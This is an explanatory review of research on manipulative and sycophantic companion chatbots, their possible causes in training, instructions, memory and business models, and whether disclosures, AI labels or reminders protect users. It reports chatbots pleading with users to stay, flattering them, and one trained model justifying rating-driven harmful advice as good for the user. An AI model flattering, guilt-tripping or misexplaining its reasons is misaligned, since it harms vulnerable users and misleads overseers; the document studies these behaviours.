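OpenAI admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and to explain known limitations. In its two posts, it named the kinds of reward signal involved but didn't say how much weight each one had, and it called its diagnosis an "early assessment". Only OpenAI could test that diagnosis directly, by training the model again without the thumbs-up signal and seeing whether the flattery disappeared.

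### Training for warmth

Companies also train models to sound friendly, and this can increase sycophancy without any further training on ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing their meaning. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and fine-tuned models the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

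The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The averages for the four sets of questions ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 points, below the 10 to 30 points mentioned in the paper's abstract. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the researchers' illustration, someone who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model replies with sympathy and agrees.

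Fine-tuning of any kind might have done this damage, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These cold models did roughly as well as the original models or better. With one exception, the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would miss the problem.

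It is still unclear why warmth has this effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so warmth and agreement tend to occur together in human text. In earlier training, raters may also have taught the models to favour warmth over correctness.

The study measured wrong answers, not clinginess, so it doesn't show whether warm chatbots are also clingy. When a user says goodbye, a warm chatbot that avoids contradicting people might wish them good night, or it might imitate an affectionate host and urge them to stay. Sending the same goodbyes to the original and warm versions of one model would help show whether warmth makes it clingier.

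### Character instructions and memory

An operator can change a chatbot's behaviour by writing a system prompt, without any training. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) print the full prompt they used to make GPT-4o take users' side in personal conflicts. The prompt instructs the model to respond as someone who believes the user was not in the wrong, to be polite and empathic, and to keep its instructions secret, but it never mentions flattery or manipulation. Instructions to be warm also sometimes made models less accurate in the warmth study, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

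Instructions can also make a chatbot seem more human. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people, most of them young, talk to versions of Google's Gemini instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth. Compared with the least warm version, people rated the medium version 1.0 point more human-like on a seven-point scale, and the warmest version 1.3 points more. The effect may vary by country. In a six-country experiment with 2,400 people, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave a chatbot a name, emojis, varying response times and a warmer manner. Together, these features made it seem more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but had no clear effect in Egypt, India or Japan. They also did not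 increase trust in every country.

A character whose instructions describe, for example, a devoted partner who hates being alone would readily say "You're leaving already?" A user, rather than the company, may have written that description. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, and De Freitas's team tested popular characters on that app and two others.

A chatbot could use stored notes to make the line more personal, for example by adding that the user has nobody else to talk to that evening. After the April episode, OpenAI reported that memory sometimes worsens the effects of sycophancy, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, background details about users allowed the chatbot to single out the susceptible ones.

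However, long-term memory probably didn't cause the farewells in the audit, because the researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations. The line also continued, "We were just starting to get to know each other!", which would make more sense with a new user.

### What companies get paid for

A company's business model influences its chatbot indirectly, through the training, instructions and product versions the company chooses. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and all three bring in more money when people keep using the app. At the time of the audit, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai showed ads, and every app except Flourish sold premium extras.

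The measure of success a company uses affects how its chatbot behaves. Training on ratings encourages flattery, which people like, but might discourage pleas like Jessie's, which people did not enjoy. Rewarding the number of messages sent would encourage those pleas.

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they get what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and regards returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people may also return because a chatbot flatters them, and a count of visits can't separate the two reasons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The memo he linked to included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

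Choosing between finished versions can have much the same effect as training. If a company tests several versions and releases the one people return to most, it favours whatever brought them back, even if return rates played no part in training. Some users also want the more agreeable product. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily, but some of them protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026).

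De Freitas and his co-authors see Flourish's clean record as evidence that a company's design goals affect its chatbot's behaviour. That is plausible, but Flourish also differs from the other apps in its sources of revenue, and perhaps in its model and system prompt. A comparison of six apps can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of its purpose.

### Who could find the cause?

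Most tests that could explain why a chatbot says "You're leaving already?" involve changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. Outsiders can run few of them.

| Possible cause | Who could check | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | The developer, in part; nobody yet can reliably trace one line to its sources | How often the model produces such lines before any fine-tuning |
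| Training on approval | The developer | Replies from versions trained with and without the ratings |
| Training for warmth | Whoever did the fine-tuning | Replies from versions trained on warm and neutral rewrites of the same conversations |
| Character instructions | The app operator, or the user who created the character | Replies from the same model with the instructions removed |
| Memory | The app operator | Replies to the same goodbye with and without the stored notes |
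| Business model | The company's managers | Records of the goals that staff pursued and of how they chose which version to release |

When one company trains a chatbot's model and another writes its instructions, each may know only part of why the chatbot behaves as it does. In 2020, for example, Replika was using OpenAI's technology.

Even someone with full access could reach the wrong conclusion by testing the causes one at a time. Each change in OpenAI's April update looked beneficial on its own, but together they caused problems. Similarly, a character's instructions might produce clingy farewells only in a model already trained for warmth.

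Outsiders could still learn more than the audit revealed if they sent the same goodbyes to many characters on one app. If some characters nearly always pleaded and others never did, the characters' instructions would be the likely cause. If they all pleaded equally often, the cause would more likely be the underlying model or instructions that the app gives to every character.

Asking a chatbot why it wrote something manipulative would not settle what caused it. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although it had learned to give that advice because the advice earned better ratings.

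## Why might disclosure protect users?

When a chatbot writes "You're leaving already?", the user usually can't see the training, instructions or business goals behind the message. Disclosure would show some of them. The idea predates today's chatbots, and an early version concerned robot toys.

### Lifting the curtain

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots. The group wrote five rules and published them online in 2011. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprinted them with minor corrections. The group addressed its rules to the people who design, sell and use robots, rather than to robots as the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had done with his laws, because it regarded a robot as a tool that can't be responsible for anything.

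The fourth rule is that robots should not be designed deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, and that their "machine nature should be transparent". The group had no objection to robot pets, which it expected to comfort people who couldn't keep an animal. But it feared that once an owner was attached to one, the manufacturer could claim that the robot had needs or desires, and the owner or her family might pay to satisfy them. Replika reportedly sent blurred "romantic selfies" to a user without a paid subscription, which comes close to this.

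The group's remedy allowed a robot to give the illusion of intelligence as long as anyone who owned or dealt with it could "lift the curtain". The phrase comes from *The Wizard of Oz*, in which an ordinary man works the wizard from behind a curtain. People should be able to find out what the robot is, and perhaps also "what it was really manufactured to do". An owner may know that her robot dog is a machine, for example, but not that its maker designed it to sell her accessories. The group suggested bar codes on robots, or a public register of what each one does, but left the details open. It found this rule the hardest of the five to word.

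Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write the rules, explained the thinking behind them in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016). She wrote that the academics at the meeting had all seen people become confused about what robots are, and thought companies and governments could exploit the confusion. They didn't want people to invest too much in a machine, for example by hiring a house sitter so that a robot wouldn't be lonely.

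### Objections to the fourth rule

Collins (2017) argues in *Vulnerable users* that the rule is fundamentally flawed because it doesn't define "deceptive", "vulnerable" or "machine nature". The last gap matters most for disclosure, because each meaning of "machine nature" would require a different notice. For a companion chatbot, the term could mean that it is software, that it works by predicting words, or that it exists to earn money for its operator.

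Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, questions whether a robot's emotions must be an illusion. Scientists still debate what emotions and intelligence are in humans, so he sees no reason to rule out in advance that machines could have them. A notice can avoid taking a side in that debate by reading "this is a computer program" instead of "this has no feelings." Bryson answers such objections by saying that people would still have made the machine, whatever it became capable of, and that its makers could follow the rule by being open about its new nature.

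Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, call the rule a step in the right direction but doubt that reminders will do much. They argue that deception doesn't require an intention to deceive. Some people with dementia believe that a therapy doll is a real baby and are prepared to give up their own bed for it, although its makers designed it as a children's toy. Similarly, someone who believes that a robot cares about her has a false belief even if nobody wanted her to have it. Sharkey and Sharkey would judge such deceptions by the harm they are likely to do.

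Scheutz suggested in 2011 that the law should make robots continually remind users that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that reminders would prevent attachment, because people become attached even to bomb-disposal robots and robot vacuum cleaners, which nobody mistakes for living things. Reminders might also spoil the comfort that a robot pet gives to an anxious patient.

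Bryson thinks experiments should determine whether honesty makes robots less comforting, and she expects that robots can engage people's emotions without deceiving them, as fictional characters do. If she is right, users may lose little when chatbots are honest. But her comparison also supports the other doubt, because people who can love a character they know is fictional may also feel guilty towards a chatbot they know is software.

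Disclosure may offer more protection against deception that conceals what a system can really do. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on consent and social robots, uses Danaher's distinction between this kind of concealment and presenting something false on the surface. Concealment is the more serious problem because a person's expectations leave her vulnerable, and she can't consent to a danger she doesn't know about. A user may realize that a companion's affection isn't real but not know that its operator uses what she confides to choose advertisements.

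### From a notice to a different decision

The argument that disclosure protects chatbot users has five steps, and each depends on the one before:

1. The operator discloses a true and relevant fact, such as an instruction to keep users talking.
2. The user notices the disclosure.
3. She understands what it means for her own conversation.
4. She comes to see the chatbot differently, perhaps as a salesperson rather than a friend.
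5. She responds differently, perhaps by closing the app when she had planned to.

Even if each step in the chain worked for 80% of the users who reached it, only about a third of users would be protected.

Operators know things that users can't easily find out, including the system prompt. But a dishonest operator could publish a harmless-sounding version of the prompt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who favour disclosing a chatbot's purpose, acknowledge this weakness and conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An honest operator may also be unable to explain its chatbot's behaviour, because it may not know why the chatbot tries to keep users from leaving.

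Researchers can make a disclosure hard to miss. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a card before the chat and a banner during it, and 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it. However, 29.5% of the people who saw no label also said they remembered one, so memory is an imperfect test of attention. People who see the same banner every evening may stop reading it.

People can take a warning as a recommendation. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, gives the example of a client who learns that her financial adviser has invested in the fund he recommends, and concludes that he must know it well. People can also understand a warning but assume that it applies to someone else. Many patients accept that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few can imagine their own doctor being affected. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning label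 might also give users a false sense that they understand how the system works, which could make them rely on it more.

**Seeing the chatbot differently.** The main support for this step is a theory from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with persuasion attempts. For example, a shopper who has learned that "only two left" is often a sales tactic will read those words more sceptically. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) report that the 1994 article has grown in importance since it appeared.

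The theory suggests that disclosure works best when it tells people something new about a persuader's motives. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr support this with research on sponsored Facebook posts, and add that disclosure does little where the intent to persuade is already obvious. Someone who knows she is using a chatbot learns nothing about its operator's motives from an "AI" label.

Persuasion knowledge also has to come to mind at the right moment, and using it takes mental effort, as Campbell and Kirmani argued in a 2000 paper summarised in the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*. A tired user in an upsetting conversation may struggle to make that effort. According to Williams, Fitzsimons and Block, people are also more likely to apply persuasion knowledge to an open attempt at persuasion than to a simple question, which can change their behaviour without their realising it. Users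 may therefore be less likely to apply it to "You're leaving already?", although that question is more pointed than most.

People who recognise persuasion do not always resist it. *An Examination of Mediation* explains that they respond in ways that suit their own goals. A lonely user might recognise a chatbot's plea to stay as persuasion and still choose to stay. If she made that choice knowingly, the disclosure arguably worked.

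More worryingly, a user might think less of the chatbot but still give in to its manipulation. Ibrahim and colleagues found roughly this when they warned people about flattery. They suggest that warnings may affect people's deliberate judgement of a chatbot, while flattery works through the feeling of being understood, which their warnings didn't reduce. They also cite an earlier study in which flattery still influenced people who recognised it as insincere.

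*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studied a chatbot that secretly adapted to users' bodily signals. After the researchers disclosed this, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, with no matching change in how far their attitudes moved. The disclosure always came between the earlier and later conversations, so the lower ratings may just reflect the order of the conversations.

### When disclosure adds pressure

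Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow bad advice. In their first experiment, Sah and colleagues recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, who chose between two dice lotteries. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Most advisers had a conflict of interest, because they would win a prize only if the other person chose B. Most of these advisers recommended B.

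Among people told to choose B, 53% did so when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict, compared with 81% when the adviser disclosed it in writing. Those who received the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the American word for a beggar. People hear "I gain if you choose B" as a request for a favour, although it is meant as a warning. In a second experiment with more valuable prizes, disclosure raised compliance from 36% to 82%.

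*Insinuation anxiety*, a later paper by the same researchers, describes another source of pressure. After a disclosure, turning down the advice can feel like accusing the adviser of bias.

It makes a large difference who discloses the conflict. In a third experiment, 84% of people followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict, but only 52% did when they read about it in the researchers' instructions. This experiment had no group without a disclosure, but in the first experiment, 53% of people who didn't know about the conflict followed the advice. Disclosure by the researchers may therefore have avoided the extra pressure without giving much protection. In other experiments, the pressure fell when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

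These people were all dealing with a human adviser who stood to lose a prize. A chatbot user usually has no such person to disappoint, which should weaken the effect. But many people were polite to Jessie, the chatbot in the farewell experiments, even when its messages pressed them to stay. If some of the pressure carries over to companion chatbots, the disclosure should not come from the character itself. "I should tell you that I'm supposed to keep you here" is honest, but a user who is fond of the character could hear it as another plea to stay. A notice from the app, displayed outside the conversation, might avoid this.

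### Five kinds of disclosure

"Disclosure" covers notices with very different content. The table gives an example of each kind, as it might appear to a user who has just said goodbye and received the reply "You're leaving already?" Ibrahim and colleagues used the first notice in their experiment, and the others are invented.

| Kind | What it reveals | What the user might read | What she still wouldn't know |
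|---|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | That she is talking to an AI | "This chatbot is AI, not human." | Whether anyone wants her to stay |
| Training disclosure | The data and methods used to train the model | "We trained this model on replies that users rated highly. Affectionate replies often scored well." | Whether that training produced this line |
| Behaviour warning | A general tendency of the system | "This chatbot may urge you to stay when you say goodbye." | Whether it is doing so now, and why |
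| Intent disclosure | What the operator has instructed the chatbot to achieve, and how | "We have instructed this chatbot to prolong conversations by appealing to your feelings." | Which messages serve that aim |
| Tactic disclosure | A manipulative technique in a particular message | "This message may be trying to make you feel guilty about leaving." | Whether anyone intended it |

Persuasion-knowledge theory favours intent and tactic disclosures, because they cover what a persuader wants and how it tries to get it. But an intent disclosure can reveal only aims that someone has set. If a chatbot's emotional plea is a by-product of training on users' ratings, the operator might have instructed it only to "be a friendly companion". Publishing that instruction would be honest, but it would make the plea look innocent.

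A tactic disclosure avoids this problem because it describes the message, not its cause. Smith and colleagues built an interface that marks manipulative messages during the conversation, and it greatly reduced the chatbot's influence in their experiment. But such a system has to judge every message, so it could flag a harmless "I enjoyed our chat" or miss a subtle hook such as "one more thing". Users who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

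### Opening the training data

Some campaigners want companies to disclose the training data itself. *Demand Transparency in AI Training Data*, a Change.org petition from May 2026, concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It warns that companies could use synthetic data (text produced specially for training) to give a model a particular emotional character at this stage. Users who later became close to the model would be responding to a personality that the company had designed without telling them.

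The petition asks companies to disclose how much synthetic data they use in pretraining, where it comes from and what it is for. It also calls for independent audits and a ban on engineering a model's emotional character in pretraining unless the company discloses the work and submits it to an ethical review. The page shows only 27 signatures, and the drafters name a Claude model as a co-author. They are concerned about the interests of AI systems as well as users.

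The concern has some basis, since the warmth study showed that training data can change how a model treats sad users. But that study used fine-tuning, and the petition gives no example of a company using pretraining data to make users attached to a chatbot. The petition's claim that no independent safety evaluation is meaningful without knowledge of the synthetic data is also too strong, because De Freitas and his co-authors measured manipulative farewells without seeing any training data.

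### Disclosure for researchers, regulators and courts

Few users would read a description of a training dataset, but a disclosure can still protect them if somebody else can act on it. Researchers with access to an app's instructions and past versions could test possible causes of its pleading with users to stay, which outsiders can only guess at. A regulator could compare what a company has declared with what its chatbot does. If a company stated that its companions never discourage users from leaving, but an audit found that they did after half of all goodbyes, the regulator could pursue the company for a specific false statement.

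The fifth of the Principles of Robotics deals with how courts would find out who is responsible for a robot. Boden and colleagues compare cars, which have a registered keeper in Britain, with dogs, which at the time didn't need one. They thought robots should be more like cars, so that someone harmed by one could start to trace who was responsible. They suggested a searchable online licence naming the manufacturer and the person who acquired the robot, which could also describe what the robot does. A similar record for a companion chatbot might name the model's developer, the app's operator and the character's author.

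Records could also help a court decide what a company should have known. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that developers and sellers share responsibility for a harmful deception they should have foreseen, even if they didn't intend it. An internal test showing that a chatbot often pleaded with users not to leave would be strong evidence that its operator could have foreseen the harm.

A duty to disclose might change the product, because a company that has to publish the instruction "make users feel guilty when they leave" may delete it instead. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the chatbot's instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

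But disclosure can also ease a persuader's conscience. In the first dice experiment, advisers whose partner had chosen B could pick either lottery for themselves. Of those who had disclosed their conflict, 62% took the better lottery, compared with 33% of those who had not. Sah and colleagues suggest that disclosing made them feel less guilty about their bad advice. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance. A company might similarly hold users solely responsible for any harm once they have read the warning.

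### Rival proposals

Critics of disclosure would rather change the product than inform the user. Sharkey and Sharkey want manufacturers to prove that a robot is safe before they sell it for sensitive uses, as drug companies must for medicines. Robots that care for babies, young children or vulnerable older people would be illegal by default until their makers had shown convincing evidence of a benefit. A similar rule for companion chatbots would mean that users didn't have to protect themselves, but it would also delay products that help people. The trials would have to be long, because emotional dependence develops over months.

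In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, law professor Martin Skladany proposes "datarails", a legal ban on including research in behavioural economics and neuroscience in AI training data. The ban would cover, for example, studies of loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. He would allow exceptions for specialised medical and educational systems. Companies would have to document what they removed and give inspectors a random sample of their data, so the proposal relies on disclosure to regulators.

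Skladany concedes that a model might learn human weaknesses from ordinary writing, but he doesn't think this excuses companies from acting now. The problem is especially serious for emotional manipulation, because a model needs no neuroscience to write "You're leaving already?" The list of strategies that Sabour and colleagues gave one chatbot didn't make it more successful overall. But the underlying model had probably already been trained on text about such strategies, so this result doesn't show how a model trained without that research would behave.

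Michal Luria, who co-wrote the *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* report, wants chatbots to be less humanlike, at least by default. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, accepts that disclosure can be important, but points out that most people already know they aren't talking to a human and feel a connection anyway. She would remove the cues that encourage this feeling, such as a well-timed "hmm", a pause as if in thought or a claim to enjoy the conversation. A companion chatbot could still offer emotional support without adding "I also feel that way sometimes."

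Her proposal would rule out lines such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" Some users would miss them, since they chose a companion for its personality. The proposal would do less about flattery, which doesn't depend on a warm style, or about teasers like ChatGPT's, which can make people curious even when the chatbot has no personality.

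## Does it help to tell people that they are talking to a machine?

How much it helps to tell users that they are talking to a machine, whether once or repeatedly, depends on what they already believe. A Meta chatbot assured a 76-year-old man that he was talking to a real woman, and he apparently believed it. If a notice had convinced him that she was software, he would have had no reason to visit the address the chatbot gave him.

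More people could make his mistake as operators put AI on phone lines and in messaging apps, where users expect a person and there may be no screen to show a label. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) warn in *Disclosure by Design* that people who don't realise they are talking to an AI may share private information, trust bad advice or fall for fraud. A label tells these people what they are talking to.

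Most people who use companion chatbots already know they are talking to a machine, because they chose an app that offers AI characters. Almost all the chatbot users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation. One of them still found it comforting, because "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in it.

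A user who already knows she is talking to a machine learns nothing new from the notice "This chatbot is AI, not human." At most, it can remind her of that fact if she has stopped thinking about it. The reminder might still help, but most experiments on AI labels provide little evidence about this, because they compare people who think a machine wrote to them with people who think a person did.

### Feeling heard and feeling close

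Researchers isolate the effect of a label by showing people the same words and changing only the stated author. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak did this in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Participants described a difficult situation they had been in and received a reply written by either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers told them that the reply came from a person or from an AI, regardless of which had written it. People felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when they were told that an AI had.

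Wakslak said in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects were about equally large and "essentially cancel each other out". So with honest labels, the AI's replies did about as well as the human ones. People with a more positive view of AI marked its replies down less, and regular users of companion chatbots may well be among them.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. People rated identical AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. The difference came mainly from messages that emphasised shared feelings and care. If this carries over to manipulation, telling users they are talking to a machine might weaken "I need you!" more than it weakens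 flattery, because "I need you!" only works if the user believes somebody is there to need them.

Participants in those studies also preferred a human when they wanted emotional engagement, and some were willing to wait for one. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she has nobody else can't make that choice.

An AI label tends to lower people's ratings only slightly. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice as less empathic when it was labeled as written by an AI rather than a human (effect size 0.27). Advice credited to a human with AI assistance was rated no better than advice credited to an AI alone.

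Other experiments have found even less effect. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice to a friend facing a break-up. In their first experiment, with 641 people, labelling the advice as written by a person or an AI had no statistically significant effect on any rating. The researchers had excluded 288 others who couldn't recall what the instructions had told them about the author. For a second experiment, with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot.

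This time, the AI label lowered the advice's rated quality from 3.91 to 3.60 on a five-point scale. It also lowered ratings of how much the author seemed to share the friend's feelings, from 3.41 to 3.08. It had no clear effect on whether the author seemed to recognise those feelings. Participants were judging advice meant for somebody else, though, so people in distress might react differently.

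How close people feel to a chatbot bears more directly on dependence than how they rate a single message. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, asked students in Germany personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. After each answer, the students read their partner's answer to the same question. The researchers had prepared the partners' answers in advance, some written by real students and the others by Google's PaLM 2 model in the role of invented students.

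The part of the study that varied the label had 334 participants. They rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. After the conversation, people who believed their partner was human averaged 4.17, and people who believed it was an AI averaged 3.72. The effect size was about 0.25, close to the one for medical advice.

The AI label did not stop people from growing closer to their partner during the conversation. Closeness rose by 1.03 points among people who thought they were talking to an AI, compared with 1.21 points among those who thought they were talking to a human. More than half of the final gap in closeness between the two groups existed before the personal questions began, which suggests that the label mainly made people start out more distant. Even those who rightly believed that an AI had written the answers felt about a point closer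 by the end, although the memories in those answers were not real.

Participants were 18 to 35 years old, and the researchers excluded anyone with mental health problems. The conversation lasted about 15 minutes, and the answers couldn't be adapted to what the participant had written. A companion chatbot that remembers last week's conversation has many more chances to build a connection with a user who is distant at first.

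### Persuasion under a label

A user can feel less close to a chatbot and still follow its suggestions, so researchers have also measured whether labels reduce its influence. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was attributed to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert, or to no one. On average, the messages moved people's support by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

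The AI label made no detectable difference to the messages' influence, although 92% of participants who saw a label believed it. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the messages' influence by more than about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the average shift. Messages labeled as AI moved people about one point less than messages labeled as human, but this could be due to chance. The difference was clear only among older participants, at about three points.

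Gallegos and her co-authors chose topics on which few people have firm views, corrected factual errors in the messages and described the AI as an expert. They point out that factual arguments may persuade people regardless of who wrote them, and that a label might matter more for personal appeals. A guilt trip is a personal appeal, because it needs someone to feel guilty towards. The experiment also dates from 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

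Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether a chatbot's label affects how well it persuades people. Each of the 955 participants named a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and GPT-4o argued against it over two rounds of chat. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, while others had read that their partner was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. Making the chatbot sound more human did not matter either.

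The label "expert" only implied that the partner was human. In comments afterwards, 45% of the people who saw this label clearly described a human partner, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest didn't write enough to tell. The result was the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

In August 2026, a similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories found the opposite. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) expected people to be more open to correction from a machine, because it might seem neutral and can't look down on them. The experiment had about 550 participants, including a control group. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 points among those who believed they were debating a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants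 saw the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.

The gap may be somewhat too large, because Ballot's team excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. This removed sceptical people, who may be harder to persuade, from only one of the groups. Those excluded were about as confident in their theories as the others, but they could still have differed in how suspicious they were. The researchers suggest that their result also differs from Boissin's because health matters more to people personally, and because people may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment.

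If Ballot and colleagues are right, disclosing that a chatbot is a machine can nearly halve its influence on people who would otherwise take it for a human. Disclosure would then be a safeguard against impersonation, but it would also make a chatbot less persuasive when it is correcting a false belief, as it was in this study. The finding is much weaker evidence about companion users, who already know they are talking to a machine. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, an AI label did not weaken the effect of flattery. Two later experiments, one on flattery and one on political persuasion, included a plain AI label alongside stronger disclosures.

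### Could reminders make things worse?

New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders could be useless or even harmful. The article interprets earlier research and doesn't report a test of reminders. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument.

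One argument against reminders is based on several studies in which people felt strongly attached to chatbots they knew weren't human. If knowing this didn't prevent the attachment, there is little reason to expect a reminder to prevent it. This is the best-supported part of the argument, and the label experiments are consistent with it. But it doesn't quite settle whether reminders help, because people can know that a chatbot isn't human without having that in mind while they talk to it.

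They then argue that reminders could deepen attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot because they believe that, since it isn't human, it won't judge them or gossip about them at school or work. Decades of research on human relationships show that confiding in someone tends to increase closeness. Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine might therefore encourage them to share more and become more attached. Companion apps also don't owe users the confidentiality that therapists do.

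Each step in this argument has some support, but nobody seems to have tested all of them together, and Kleinert's experiment offers some evidence against the argument. Students who thought their partner was an AI did not reveal more about themselves than students who thought their partner was human. In both groups, words about themselves, their emotions and other people made up about 34% of their answers. The students who thought their partner was an AI also gave answers that were about 8% shorter, and felt less close to their partner. However, these students were answering set questions for a study, and someone with a secret she is ashamed of has more reason to prefer a listener that can't gossip.

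The third concern is that reminders could distress users. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort in a chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person. Someone who feels supported only by her companion might feel lonelier each time the app reminds her that it's a machine. At worst, they fear that stressing that a companion is out of reach in this world could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They base this fear partly on the final message of a young person who had died, which can't show how common the risk is.

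*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) includes a more recent example of this sadness. While confiding in a companion, one participant wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as if there was no one else. A reminder could make that feeling worse, but the participant had it without one, and much of the pain seems to have come from lacking other people to talk to.

Supporters of reminders can reply that some users do lose sight of what they are talking to. A notice from the app would at least contradict a character that claims to be real. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) reports, from an interview with Campos-Castillo, that New York's reminder must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". A user who stays online because she thinks her companion will be hurt might learn something from that, or at least be glad to hear it again.

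*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), the 21-day trial, offers some indirect support for reminding people that they are talking to a machine. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. A reminder might reduce that effect if it made the chatbot seem less human. But the trial did not assign people to see the chatbot as more or less human, so other differences between participants could explain the link. The result also doesn't show that a reminder would change how human the chatbot seems to someone who has used it for months.

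A search in December 2026 found no trial of periodic reminders among regular users of companion chatbots. Such a trial could randomly assign users to get reminders on a fixed schedule, reminders that pause during upsetting conversations, or no reminders. After several weeks, researchers could compare the groups' attachment, loneliness and distress, and how much they had confided in the chatbot. The trial would need close monitoring because the users whose reactions matter most are also those most at risk of harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on the wording and timing of reminders rather than rejecting them altogether. They suspect that a reminder does less harm in a casual conversation than when a user has come to the chatbot because she is lonely.

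### Answering when asked

Another approach lets users decide when to be told that they are talking to a machine. In March 2026, Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed "disclosure by design", in which a model always says plainly that it is an AI when someone asks. They want developers to build this behaviour into the model so that it works over the phone and in apps whose operators have left out an AI label.

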